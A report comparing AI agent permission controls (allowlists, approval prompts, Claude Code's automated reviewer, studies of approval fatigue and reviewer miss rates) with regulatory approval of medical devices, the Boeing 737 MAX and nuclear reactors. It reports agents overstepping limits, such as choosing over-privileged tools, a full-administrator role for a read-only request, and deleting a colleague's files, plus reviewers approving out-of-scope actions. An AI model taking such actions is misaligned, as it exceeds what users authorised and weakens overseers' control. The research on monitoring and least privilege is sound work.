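| Ask | Pay an invoice | The supplier is on file and the amount is €500 or less |
| Allow | Read an invoice | The invoice is in this year's folder |
| Allow | Send an email | The recipient works at the company |
| Deny | Anything else | No other rule matches |

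One morning the agent proposes four calls:

| Proposed call | Matching rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read invoice 114 from March | Read an invoice | The call runs at once |
| Pay €320 to a stationery supplier on file | Pay an invoice | The agent waits for an employee to decide |
| Delete a duplicate copy of invoice 114 | Delete a file | The software refuses |
| Convert $400 to euros with a currency tool | None | The software refuses |

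Converting the currency would have harmed nobody, but whoever wrote the policy did not think of invoices in dollars. Default-deny blocks every action the policy leaves out, whether harmless or dangerous. Permission also depends on the arguments, not just the tool. If the agent proposed paying the same supplier €900, no payment rule would match and the software would refuse without asking anyone.

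Commercial products use much the same rules. According to Anthropic, its programming agent, Claude Code, checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first rule that matches. *Permissions*, a manual page for Docker's agent software, puts allow rules ahead of ask rules. The order can change the outcome. Suppose one rule allows email to colleagues and another requires approval before any attachment is sent. An agent emailing an attachment to a colleague would need approval under Anthropic's order but not under Docker's.

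Products also differ in what they do when no rule matches. Claude Code has several permission modes that set this default. Manual mode prompts the user. The stricter dontAsk mode refuses any call that would otherwise have led to a prompt, according to Anthropic. Deny rules apply in every mode, including one that skips the prompts.

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that runs on a separate machine, where the agent can neither read nor change the rules. By default, the gateway denies any tool missing from the policy. An unlisted call fails under both dontAsk and the gateway. A permission prompt is weaker because, although the agent cannot proceed alone, the user can approve any call on the spot.

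### What an entry can describe

The simplest entry in a permission list names a tool. In Kodathala's gateway, each tool also has a list of the roles that may use it, so an owner might be able to delete files when a guest cannot. But permission to use a tool can cover very different actions, such as emailing a lunch invitation to a colleague and emailing a customer database to a stranger.

The gateway can separate those cases with rules about arguments, such as limits on file locations, web addresses, recipients and the amount of data an agent writes. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) takes the limits from the user's own request. If someone asks for a new entry dated yesterday for 23.50, the agent may draft one entry with that date and amount. An entry for 2,350 does not match, so the system refuses it or asks what the user meant.

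Some calls are dangerous only because of what the agent has already read, so the software has to keep track of the whole session. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) gives the example of network access, which an agent needs to look up the weather but should not use after reading sensitive files. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes that a session stay marked as having handled sensitive data even after the agent gives up access to the files, since the model may still be using what it read.

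Permission can also depend on the task. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent has no fixed program to analyze, and that the permissions it needs become known only when the user states a task.

Parkinson and colleagues illustrate the problem with a coding assistant connected to GitHub, which hosts software projects. One common kind of access token lets the assistant use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every project the user can access. Summarizing the open issues in one project takes two read-only tools. A token limited to reading that project would fit this task exactly, but the user might next ask the assistant to fix a failing build, which requires writing code.

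Zhu and Wang's system issues a short-lived permission for each request, which can narrow the agent's standing permissions but never widen them. If a user asks the agent to find duplicate records, show them and delete the one the user picks, the agent at first gets permission only to read. After the user picks a record, the agent gets permission to delete only that record.

An entry such as "run any script" undoes a detailed policy, because a script can do almost anything that the computer's user can do. Adding it to the invoice policy would largely undo the ban on deleting files. A single approval can have the same effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 user reports, describes a prompt to run a Python setup script. The command looks routine, but a user who approves it authorizes whatever code the file contains.

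Broad entries are common. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. Five percent allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent to allowing any command. Anthropic does not make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those with rules. If they are shares of all users, nearly everyone with a shell rule had one that permits almost any command.

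### Narrow tools and general commands

The choice of entries in a permission list influences how developers build agents. They can give an agent general command-line access, which is flexible but hard to describe in a list. They can also build tools that each do one job, such as searching text, and can be listed precisely.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode in which a second AI model reviews Claude Code's riskier tool calls. Tools on a built-in allowlist, including those for reading files and searching text, run without review because they cannot change anything. Edits inside the project folder also skip review, because programmers can inspect them later in the project's version history. Most shell commands, web requests and connections to outside tools go to the reviewer. A developer who wants an agent to work without interruption therefore has a reason to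 supply a narrow tool for each frequent job.

Many browser agents act through clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks is useless because the same kind of click can open a page or confirm a purchase. Christodorescu and colleagues discuss ceLLMate, a system that instead applies rules to the messages a browser sends to a website, where the purpose of an action is visible. It relies on information from the website's operators. An agent with purpose-built tools avoids much of this problem, since a tool for posting comments can only post comments.

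Agents do not always use a narrow tool when they have one. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) defines over-privileged tool selection as picking a powerful tool before ruling out a weaker one that would do the job. Parkinson and colleagues report that 6 of 11 agents did this more than 30% of the time in the paper's 544 test scenarios. Anthropic describes a case in which a staff member asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control.

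Developers can reduce the problem by telling the agent how powerful each tool is. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) reran the 544 scenarios on eight models. Showing each tool's privilege level cut over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, though on most models it mainly delayed those choices until the standard tools had failed. Adding an instruction to use the least privilege helped more. In the best case, the share of scenarios a model completed without a risky tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%.

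Training can have a similar effect. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a small model to avoid authority that its task did not need. Across 400 tasks, the rate of excess authority fell by 6.99 percentage points. They recommend such training in addition to permission checks, not as a replacement.

Allowlists also need upkeep. Anthropic calls sandboxes, which confine an agent to an isolated part of a computer, safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Garner Health, an Anthropic customer, made automated review the default for all 550 employees and no longer depends on hand-maintained allowlists. This comes from Anthropic's promotion of the feature, but the burden is plausible. The invoice company would need a new entry for currency conversion, another for a supplier that sends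 spreadsheets, and more as its business changed.

### What task-specific permissions gain and cost

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested whether software could work out an agent's permissions from a description of its task. The data were 600 tasks at a fictional company with six departments. Each task was labeled with which of 15 permissions it needed. Noyan trained a small language model on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100.

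To measure exposure, Noyan gave each permission 3, 2 or 1 points according to its risk, so an agent with all 15 permissions had 31 points. Limiting agents to the permissions of their department removed 27.9% of the points on average. Adding the model's prediction for each task removed 84.4%.

But the software left 23% of the test tasks without at least one permission they needed. In a real company, those tasks would fail or prompt the user for more access. Before the experiment, Noyan had set a standard for practical use that included keeping this share below 10%, and no version of the model met the whole standard. The 84.4% figure is also inflated, because the measure of exposure counts the wrongful removal of a needed permission as a gain.

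Much of the trouble came from coarse categories. One permission covered reading any database, whether it held office phone numbers or customers' bank details. Noyan also tested fixed bans on risky combinations, such as reading a database and connecting to the internet, as a fallback for when the model was unavailable. In three departments, the bans removed 11.5–13.6% of the exposure but blocked 6–31% of legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 did not need both permissions and were blocked only because the department held both.

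Noyan concludes that splitting up the permissions would now help more than improving the model. The data are synthetic and the test set is small, so the exact percentages may not carry over to a real company. The same kind of error would probably still occur there, because no model can grant only part of a permission.

Zhu and Wang ran 306 trials of their request-based permissions on synthetic tasks, and no unsafe action went through. However, the system accepted some unsafe proposals as drafts for a person to review, at rates of 9–27% depending on the model. A stricter version eliminated those drafts but made the agents substantially less useful. Zhu and Wang consider the precision of the permissions the main remaining problem, much as Noyan does.

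In a banking test, Kodathala's gateway blocked all seven calls in which attackers had manipulated the agent, but it also blocked one legitimate payment to a new recipient. A list of known recipients blocks any first payment, even a legitimate one, until someone adds the recipient.

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured how strict limits affect everyday work. Twelve coding agents attempted 89 tasks three times each under three policies. The strictest policy allowed connections only to listed internet addresses, let the agent write only in a small part of the file system, and removed administrator rights. Compared with no limits, it lowered success rates by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points and raised the cost per task by 16% to 167%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success and the largest rise in cost.

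Seven of the 89 tasks were impossible under the strictest policy because it forbade something the task required. For 32 other tasks, the usual solution no longer worked, but a permitted alternative existed. The impossible tasks can explain a drop in success rate of at most 8 percentage points, so the agents that lost 18 points also failed tasks they could have completed within the policy.

Nobody had told the agents about the limits, so they discovered each one when an action failed. An agent that could read the permission list might waste less effort. The strictest policy also combined several restrictions, so the results do not show how much of the loss came from the network allowlist alone.

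### Asking a person

A prompt lets a person approve a harmless call that nobody foresaw, which avoids many of these losses. But people who see many prompts stop reading them closely, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic found that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August 2026 it reported a figure of 97%.

Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high acceptance rate does not prove carelessness. Anthropic also notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. That comparison is suggestive, but people can dislike a plan for reasons unrelated to safety.

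Stronger evidence comes from a controlled study in Anthropic's August report, in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer would have blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

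The reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused 6 that the reviewer would have allowed. Requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, just 6 more than the reviewer alone. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than people protecting their own files. Anthropic makes the reviewer and commissioned the study.

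The programmer and blogger Simon Willison accepts that constant prompts do not produce safe behavior. In his commentary on the report, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), he points to the 11% of dangerous commands the reviewer would have let through. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on malicious instructions hidden in material an agent reads.

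Letting people write their own rules in advance might reduce the number of prompts. Yan (2026) tested this approach in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions during a day of email and travel. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

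One group approved or refused every action. For another group, a model handled some actions and referred the rest. The remaining group wrote standing rules of "allow," "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information:

| Arrangement | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts per person |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt for every action | 59.6% | 18.0 |
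| Review by a model, with prompts for some actions | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| Rules written by the user | 39.6% | 10.9 |

The rules gave the least protection, mainly because people put off most decisions by choosing "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the prompts came, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the group that saw a prompt for everything. Perhaps writing rules made them feel safe enough to look less closely, but the study cannot confirm that. The group that wrote rules had only 35 people, some of whom joined after random assignment had ended. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference from the group that approved every action was statistically reliable.

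Even Yan's rule writers stopped a much larger share of unwanted actions than Anthropic's testers did. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, and nobody saw more than 18 prompts. Most commercial products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). The two studies differ in many other ways, but clear descriptions and fewer prompts probably help people stop unwanted actions.

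### Asking another model

Auto mode replaces most prompts with the automated reviewer, a separate AI model that evaluates each proposed call. It became the default on several Claude Code plans in August 2026. By November 12 it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains that a user's deny rules and explicit ask rules still apply before a call reaches the reviewer. Auto mode suspends allow rules broad enough to permit any code, because they would let the commands most able to cause damage bypass the reviewer.

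The reviewer receives the user's messages and the proposed calls but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve a call it should block. It compares each call with more than 20 kinds of action to block, such as mass deletion or sending internal data outside the company, and with a short list of exceptions. It also checks whether the user authorized the action. A call that raises none of these concerns goes ahead even though no one listed it as allowed, so auto mode moves Claude Code partway from default-deny to default-permit.

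Anthropic published error rates for this system in its account of how it built auto mode. A quick check screens every call that reaches the reviewer, and a slower one re-examines whatever the quick check flags:

| Test | Quick check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions wrongly blocked, out of 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions missed, out of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |

The slower check removes nearly all the needless blocks but also lets more bad actions through. At a 0.4% error rate, an agent that takes 250 ordinary actions would be wrongly blocked about once. The 17% rate for missed actions is much less certain because it comes from only 9 misses in 52 cases, which gives a standard 95% interval of about 9% to 30%. The vendor was again testing its own system, and the ordinary actions all came from Anthropic employees.

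In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" proposed code changes has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic advises people to keep reviewing actions themselves when the stakes are high.

When the reviewer blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If no user is present, the program stops.

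An outside test found that automated reviewers missed out-of-scope actions much more often. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined the reviewers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code as the agents carried out 128 tasks, such as canceling jobs and deleting old files. The reviewers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex.

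In one task, a user asked an agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose files it could delete. The agent included a colleague's files, and the reviewer approved. Of the study's 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read, so even a careful person might have missed some of them. This difficulty may also explain much of the gap between these results and the 89% in Anthropic's study, where the planted commands were plainly dangerous.

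The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating the scope, for example that the agent could delete only the user's own files in a particular project. They submitted the same actions again:

| Reviewer | Out-of-scope actions missed, before and after | Permitted actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67%, then 8% | 42%, then 2% |
| Codex | 92%, then 20–26% | 10%, then 3% |
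| Qwen Code | 80%, then 20% | 29%, then 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, although the change in Codex's wrongful blocks was not quite statistically significant. When the agents repeated the tasks from the start with the scope stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 attempts. Using a stronger reviewing model without stating the scope did not reliably help. A clear statement of what the agent may do therefore seems valuable even when a model does the checking. However, the researchers wrote the scope statements from the answer key, and a real user would have to think of the right limits unaided.

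Three rounds of testing on the same 24 out-of-scope actions in Claude Code also produced 13, 10 and 16 misses. A fixed list returns the same decision for the same call every time, which makes its mistakes easier to find and correct.

### Comparison with legal approval

Agent permission lists already share their basic parts with product law, and some researchers would add an equivalent of pre-sale review. Ravindran and Deochake tested a system that examines a tool before any agent may use it. On 16 tools, half of them malicious, its best version was right 88% of the time. Giving the system the tools' source code helped it find more dangers but also made it reject harmless, powerful tools more often. A regulator that learns more about a new product may face the same difficulty, because a capable product nearly always has some way to cause harm.

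The most obvious difference is speed. Kodathala's gateway adds at most 0.03 milliseconds to a decision, while the FDA took 89 days to create a category for IDx-DR, which was fast for a new kind of device. A wrong refusal does little harm when an agent can try another method a moment later, whereas a company may run out of money while it waits for a regulator. This makes default-deny easier to justify for an agent's actions than for whole products. The advantage disappears when a call needs a new entry on the permission list, because the work must then wait for a person.

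Legal categories also bind the people who want permission, whereas many users of agents can edit their own permission lists. According to Anthropic, a Claude Code user can change the rules while the agent is working, and the change applies from the agent's next call. Anthropic's settings table shows that approval for file edits can last until the session ends, while approval for a shell command can last permanently for that command and project. One click can turn an exception into a standing entry, much as a De Novo decision turns one company's device into a category. Unlike the FDA, which has no stake in getting the device to market sooner, the person who clicks usually wants the agent to continue working.

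Organizations can separate those roles again. Administrators can set the permission mode for everyone or turn auto mode off, and a gateway keeps the rules out of reach of both the agent and its user. Parkinson and colleagues propose a more flexible arrangement, in which an agent would start with few permissions and could borrow more for a limited time, within bounds set by its owner. Each borrowed permission would use up part of a budget, and more powerful permissions would use more of it. If an agent kept needing the same permission for legitimate work, the system would suggest that the owner add it to the permanent list. The proposal is still a design, and Parkinson and colleagues leave open how well it would work in practice.

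## Do approved categories hold designs in place?

An AI agent's owner can add an entry to a permission list in seconds, while makers of medical devices, aircraft and nuclear reactors may wait months or years for regulatory approval. Critics of approval rules argue that the delay keeps old designs in use after engineers have found better ones.

Approved categories could hold designs in place in several ways. A company may have to spend more to get approval for something new than for something familiar. Changing an approved product may cost more than leaving it alone. Some requirements also describe one particular construction, so a different design fails them even if it is safe. The evidence for each comes from a different industry, and not all of it applies to software that changes every month.

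### The cost of being first

In *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, Stern (2017) measured how long the FDA took to approve the first high-risk device of each kind. The data came from the agency's full database of premarket approvals (Stern, 2013, online discussion). According to an earlier abstract of the paper, the analysis covered approvals from 1977 to 2007 and compared each pioneer with the first competitor to follow it into the same product category.

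Pioneers spent 34% longer than followers in the approval process, a difference of 7.2 months, which implies about 21 months for followers and 28 for pioneers. Stern estimates that such a delay costs at least 7% of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*, a summary for business readers, equates the delay to 16–21% of the time a pioneer can expect to have the market to itself.

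Stern found that approval times were largely unrelated to how novel a technology was, but fell meaningfully after the FDA published objective guidelines for a product. Svempe, drawing on Stern's work, distinguishes uncertainty about how a product works from uncertainty about what its application should contain. Stern's results suggest that uncertainty about the application causes more of the delay.

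A technically ambitious device in an established category may therefore face little extra delay, while a simple device of a new kind faces a lot. That gives companies a reason to stay within existing categories, but not necessarily to use old technology. Eyenuk, for example, entered IDx's retinal category with different algorithms and cameras.

Small companies seem to be affected most. The Smith School summary reports that the share of financially constrained firms was 25–52% lower among pioneers than among followers. Approval is only one possible reason, since a pioneer also has to persuade doctors and insurers to accept an unfamiliar product.

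Stern's database contains only devices that the FDA approved, so it cannot be used to count the ideas companies abandoned. It also ends before makers could request De Novo classification directly. The pattern also does not hold everywhere. Earlier studies found that pioneers had an advantage in drug approval, and IDx-DR got through FDA review faster than its follower iPredict-DR.

A company that releases software every month would release seven more versions during the delay Stern measured, and might win approval for a version it no longer wanted to sell. The delay may not be the same length for software, but the finding about guidelines probably still applies, because any applicant needs to know what to submit. Makers of generative medical software currently have a discussion paper but no guidance, so applying first is likely to be expensive now.

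Until this year, evidence that slow device approval reduces innovation in Europe came mostly from companies' own statements. Azamatov and colleagues describe a new economic model based on the patent time that owners lose while waiting for a certificate. They estimate that three extra years of protection for class III devices would raise development effort by about 13%. Extra protection matters less for software that its maker will replace long before the patent expires, and lost months of sales are probably the larger cost in that case.

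### What happens when approval gets easier

Stern compared companies that faced the same law. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied what happened when the FDA moved whole types of device to a lower class. The main analysis covers 12 types that the agency moved from class III to class II on its own initiative. Rogers cites a survey of mostly early-stage firms that put the average cost of getting through the FDA at $75 million for the demanding class III route and $24 million for the usual class II route.

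The method, called difference-in-differences, compares two changes:

Effect = (change in reclassified device types) − (change in comparison types)

Suppose patents for a reclassified device type rise from 8 to 24 a year, while patents for similar types that stayed in class III rise from 8 to 10. The estimated effect is 16 − 2 = 14 extra patents a year, or 175% of the starting level. Subtracting the second change removes trends that affected all the devices, such as better materials.

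The FDA moved types in different years, which can distort the calculation if a type that has already moved is used as a comparison for one that moves later. Rogers therefore built a separate comparison for each event and "stacked" them into one analysis. To check the results, Rogers also used three comparison groups: types with similar earlier activity, types that treated similar ailments, and types that the FDA moved only after the study period.

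The table also includes a larger group of device types that moved from class II to class I, where most devices need no review before sale:

| Outcome | Class III to class II | Class II to class I |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Patent filings and device submissions up 140–315% | Patents up 62%, but not reliably in the preferred comparison |
| New companies | Up 600% in FDA submissions | Up 72% in patent filings |
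| Price of related procedures | No clear change | Down 32% |
| Serious adverse events | No consistent change, with a possible rise in hospitalizations | Hospitalizations down 61–71% |

The 600% increase starts from a very low base. Every ten years, a device type attracted about one completely new company before the change and about seven afterward. The least experienced firms increased their submissions by roughly 850%, compared with about 50% for the most experienced.

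Submissions jumped as soon as the change took effect, whereas patents rose gradually. Companies probably had some devices ready, including ones they already sold in Europe, that had not seemed worth the cost of premarket approval. The slower rise in patents suggests that they also began developing new ones. Patents on catheter delivery systems and on coatings grew especially fast, so the mix of patents changed as well as the number. Rogers also credits a reclassification with a breakthrough in soft contact lenses, including a patent valued at $930 million.

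This is the best evidence that a demanding category can hold back designs. But class II devices usually still need clearance, so the result is more about how hard permission is to get than about default-deny itself. Rogers left out reclassifications that companies had requested, and companies are most likely to request one when they already have something to sell. The long-run increase in patents was more than twice as large in those cases.

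In *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, a response to an earlier version of Rogers's paper, Fiedler accepts that classification can have big effects on patents and market entry. But he doubts that the effects of moving devices from class III to class II would apply to other class III devices, because the ones the FDA chose to move had very different profiles. Rogers similarly acknowledges that the FDA chose established, lower-risk types, so the results describe improvements to existing technology rather than radically new devices.

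The safety results are less certain. Of the 12 device types that moved to class II, Rogers could link only 3 to records of medical procedures, too few to adjust for how much the devices were used. If hospitalizations rose, the devices might have become more dangerous, or more patients might have been using them.

Fiedler's main objection to the safety gains in class I is that the FDA's injury database began to include reports from hospitals, distributors, volunteers and manufacturers between 1991 and 1996, around the same time that many of the devices changed class. Earlier injury counts may therefore be a poor guide to what would have happened if the devices had not changed class.

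Rogers attributes the gains mainly to lawsuits. When devices moved to class I, their makers lost a legal defense based on complying with FDA requirements. Large firms with assets to lose improved safety more than small ones did. A later round of reclassification, in 2015, supports this explanation, because makers had no such defense to lose and safety did not improve. Rogers also found a decline after adjusting for the number of procedures, but that adjustment cannot correct for a change in who files reports.

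Rogers estimates that moving a device type from class III to class II stops worsening safety once the type is about 30 years old. For a move to class I, the threshold is about 63 years. These figures are rough because they come from lines fitted to varied device types, but it makes sense that engineers and regulators need time to learn how a product fails. The FDA's category for retinal software is only eight years old. If a company retrains its model every month, some of what people learned about how the old version fails may no longer apply to the new one.

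### Changing an approved product

A company can also face new review when it changes something already approved. *Unintended consequences of the potential phase-out of gamma irradiation* gives the example of sterilization methods. A drug company that changes its method needs FDA approval before it can distribute the drug made with the new one, and a device company may need a new 510(k). The FDA is supposed to finish a 510(k) review within 90 days, but one sterilization company said the full process takes nine months. A manufacturer might reasonably keep an adequate method even if a better one exists.

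The Boeing 737 MAX is a much more serious case. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people aboard. The fullest official account of how Boeing designed the plane is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). According to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*, the committee's Democratic staff wrote the report and the committee's Republicans did not endorse it. However, the report quotes internal Boeing documents and several other investigations at length.

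#### Why Boeing kept the 737

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first certified the 737 in 1967. In January 2011, the head of Boeing's commercial aircraft division told employees that the company would probably design a new small plane instead of putting new engines on the 737. Airbus was already offering a version of its competing A320 with more efficient engines. That spring, American Airlines warned Boeing that it was about to order hundreds of Airbus planes, and by August Boeing had committed to a new version of the 737.

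An industry analyst estimated that new engines would cost about $3 billion to introduce, and a new aircraft $10 billion. Much of that gap would have existed even without certification rules, since a new plane needs new parts, tools and tests. Developing a new aircraft would also have delayed Boeing's response to Airbus.

Under the FAA's Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer can amend an existing certificate instead of applying for a new one. Boeing listed 201 significant changes between the previous 737 and the 737 MAX, and in July 2012 the FAA found that together they amounted to a significant change to the product. The changed parts, and anything they affected, then had to meet current safety standards unless an exception applied. Boeing could seek an exception for areas that a change did not affect, or where meeting the current standard would not add materially to safety or would be impractical.

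#### The cockpit and the flight-control software

Boeing sought an exception for the system that alerts 737 MAX pilots to faults. Most new airliners since 1982 have had a system that displays failures and helps the crew decide which to deal with first. The 737 had no such system, and its older alerts fell short of the current standard. In a 2012 presentation, Boeing staff warned that full compliance would be expensive, could cause delays and would significantly affect pilot training. The FAA accepted that full compliance was impractical, and the MAX kept most of the old alerts. Some experts believe that a modern system might have reduced the pilots' confusion in the two MAX crashes.

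Pilot training was a separate constraint. The FAA decides how much instruction pilots need to move between versions of an aircraft, from reading a bulletin to practicing in a full simulator. One of Boeing's design objectives for the MAX was that 737 pilots would need no simulator training to fly it. Boeing had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per plane if the airline's pilots could not fly the MAX and the previous version interchangeably. The committee's staff found that this objective led Boeing to leave out some safety features, including a backup airspeed reading calculated from other data.

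The new engines were larger, and because the 737 sits close to the ground, Boeing had to mount them farther forward and higher. This made the nose more likely to pitch up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down. A single faulty sensor could activate it at the wrong time.

In 2013 Boeing employees worried that if they emphasized that MCAS was new, "there may be greater certification and training impact," so they decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to speed trim, an existing function. A Boeing employee who was supposed to represent the FAA's interests approved the plan. Boeing maintains that it repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS by name and identified it as new. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had presented MCAS as a modification of speed trim that would rarely activate, and that FAA engineers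 therefore did not examine it in more detail.

#### How much the rules explain

Boeing's decisions depended on the rules to very different degrees:

| Decision | What the rules contributed | What Boeing contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old cockpit alerts | An amended certificate allowed an exception | Boeing argued that compliance was impractical |
| Avoid simulator training | Larger differences between versions can require more training | Boeing made this a design objective and a selling point |
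| Describe MCAS as part of speed trim | A new function might have received more scrutiny | Employees chose the description to avoid that |
| Let one sensor activate MCAS | No rule required this | Boeing assumed that pilots would respond quickly |
| Not tell the FAA about a bad simulator result | No rule encouraged this | A Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond and called the result catastrophic |

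The rules gave Boeing a reason to keep the cockpit familiar and to make new functions look like old ones, though they did not stop it from changing the engines, the tail or the flight software. Airlines had their own reasons to want a familiar cockpit, since every day a pilot spends in a simulator costs money.

An international panel of aviation authorities concluded that the FAA had followed the Changed Product Rule. The panel considered the process effective for assessing individual changes but inadequate for assessing their combined effects, how systems interact and how pilots respond. It also found no criteria for deciding when an old design can no longer support modern safety features.

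Investigators disagree about whether a new certificate would have helped. A special committee set up by the Transportation Secretary asked a range of experts, who all said it would not have led to closer scrutiny or a safer plane. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX called that conclusion "utterly incorrect," because an amended certificate had let the company avoid many newer requirements. The House committee staff also thought a new certificate might have led to a fuller review of how the plane's systems worked together.

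The engineer is more convincing about the cockpit alerts, because the current standard would have applied to a new aircraft. But a new certificate would not have made Boeing disclose its simulator result. Boeing's 787, an all-new design, also passed certification with a serious flaw. The FAA grounded it in 2013 after battery failures, and federal investigators found that Boeing had not considered the worst effects of a battery fire in its safety assessment and that the FAA had missed the omission.

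Requiring full certification for every change could also hold designs in place more firmly. If Boeing had needed a new certificate to install new engines, it might have kept selling the less efficient 737 longer.

#### What this means for frequent updates

The panel's criticism about cumulative effects applies strongly to software. A company that releases a new version every month could make 201 small changes in a couple of years, none of which looked alarming by itself. A predetermined change control plan for a medical device sets tests for individual changes, but reviewers would also need to see how the changes worked together.

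The incentive to leave an approved product alone is probably weaker for software, because updates cost much less than aircraft. If each review took as long as those of IDx-DR's updates, a company that updates its software monthly would probably combine several improvements into one application rather than abandon them. The incentive is stronger where a change ends an exemption, as it can under the grace period in Article 111 of the AI Act.

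Most software has no close equivalent to pilot training, since people seldom need a simulator to use a new version of an app. But software developers face the same temptation to describe a new function as a small extension of an old one, because changing a description is easy.

### Requirements written for one kind of machine

Some rules restrict designs more directly by describing a particular construction. The American brake standard, for example, requires a foot control. Nuclear licensing in the United States is a much larger example.

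The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed the country's current reactors under two sets of rules, Part 50 and Part 52. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) explains that both are largely tailored to large light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water. For example, they specify what must happen to the metal-clad fuel if the reactor loses its cooling water. If a reactor is instead cooled by helium and its fuel is inside ceramic-coated particles, its developer and the NRC have to work out which requirements apply and what should replace the others.

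*Part 53*, an analysis by the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that supports nuclear power, calls this mismatch a persistent source of delay and uncertainty. In 2019, Congress told the NRC to write rules that could apply to any reactor technology. The resulting rules, known as Part 53, took effect on April 29, 2026. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) describes them as less prescriptive than the older rules, which developers can still choose to use.

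#### Early results

It is too soon to know whether Part 53 will change what companies build. In November 2026 the NRC issued its first construction permit in nearly 60 years for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor. It was the third permit for an advanced reactor that year (NRC, 2026). But Part 53 had been in force for only about six months, and developers usually spend years preparing an application, so the older rules probably contributed much to these permits.

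Some developers of unconventional reactors have chosen the older rules. Nuclear News' *UIUC submits MMR construction permit application* (2026) reports that the University of Illinois applied under Part 50 for a permit to build a small gas-cooled research reactor. The university applied on March 31, six days after the NRC issued Part 53, but it had already spent years on the application, so its choice was not a judgment on the new rules.

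The link between rules and design is more direct at FANCO, which is developing a reactor cooled by lead and bismuth. Its chief executive told Nuclear Engineering International that the company had designed the reactor to be licensed under the NRC's long-standing standards, but did not say which features those standards affected. The company's approach suggests that the older rules can accommodate reactors that aren't cooled by water.

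The rules are still changing. In October the NRC finalized a rule that lets applicants use safety approvals that the Department of Energy or the Department of War has already given to demonstration reactors. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a separate 553-page proposal to revise reactor licensing more broadly. If applications increase over the next few years, it will be hard to tell how much is due to Part 53.

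#### Cost and demand

Rules written for light-water reactors were probably not the main obstacle to other designs, because companies went a long time without applying to build even light-water reactors. In September 2025 the NRC accepted the first parts of an application from Fermi America, which wants to supply power for AI. According to POWER Magazine, this was the first application for new large light-water reactors to get that far in more than 15 years. High construction costs and weak demand for new plants, which would discourage every kind of reactor, probably explain more of the gap than the wording of the rules.

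Demand has since risen. The head of X-energy, which wants to build gas-cooled reactors for the chemical company Dow, cites "incredible power demand growth" in World Nuclear News' *Application lodged for construction of Texas SMR plant*. The rules could still influence which designs benefit. If two reactors would otherwise cost about the same, investors may prefer the one whose approval is easier to predict.

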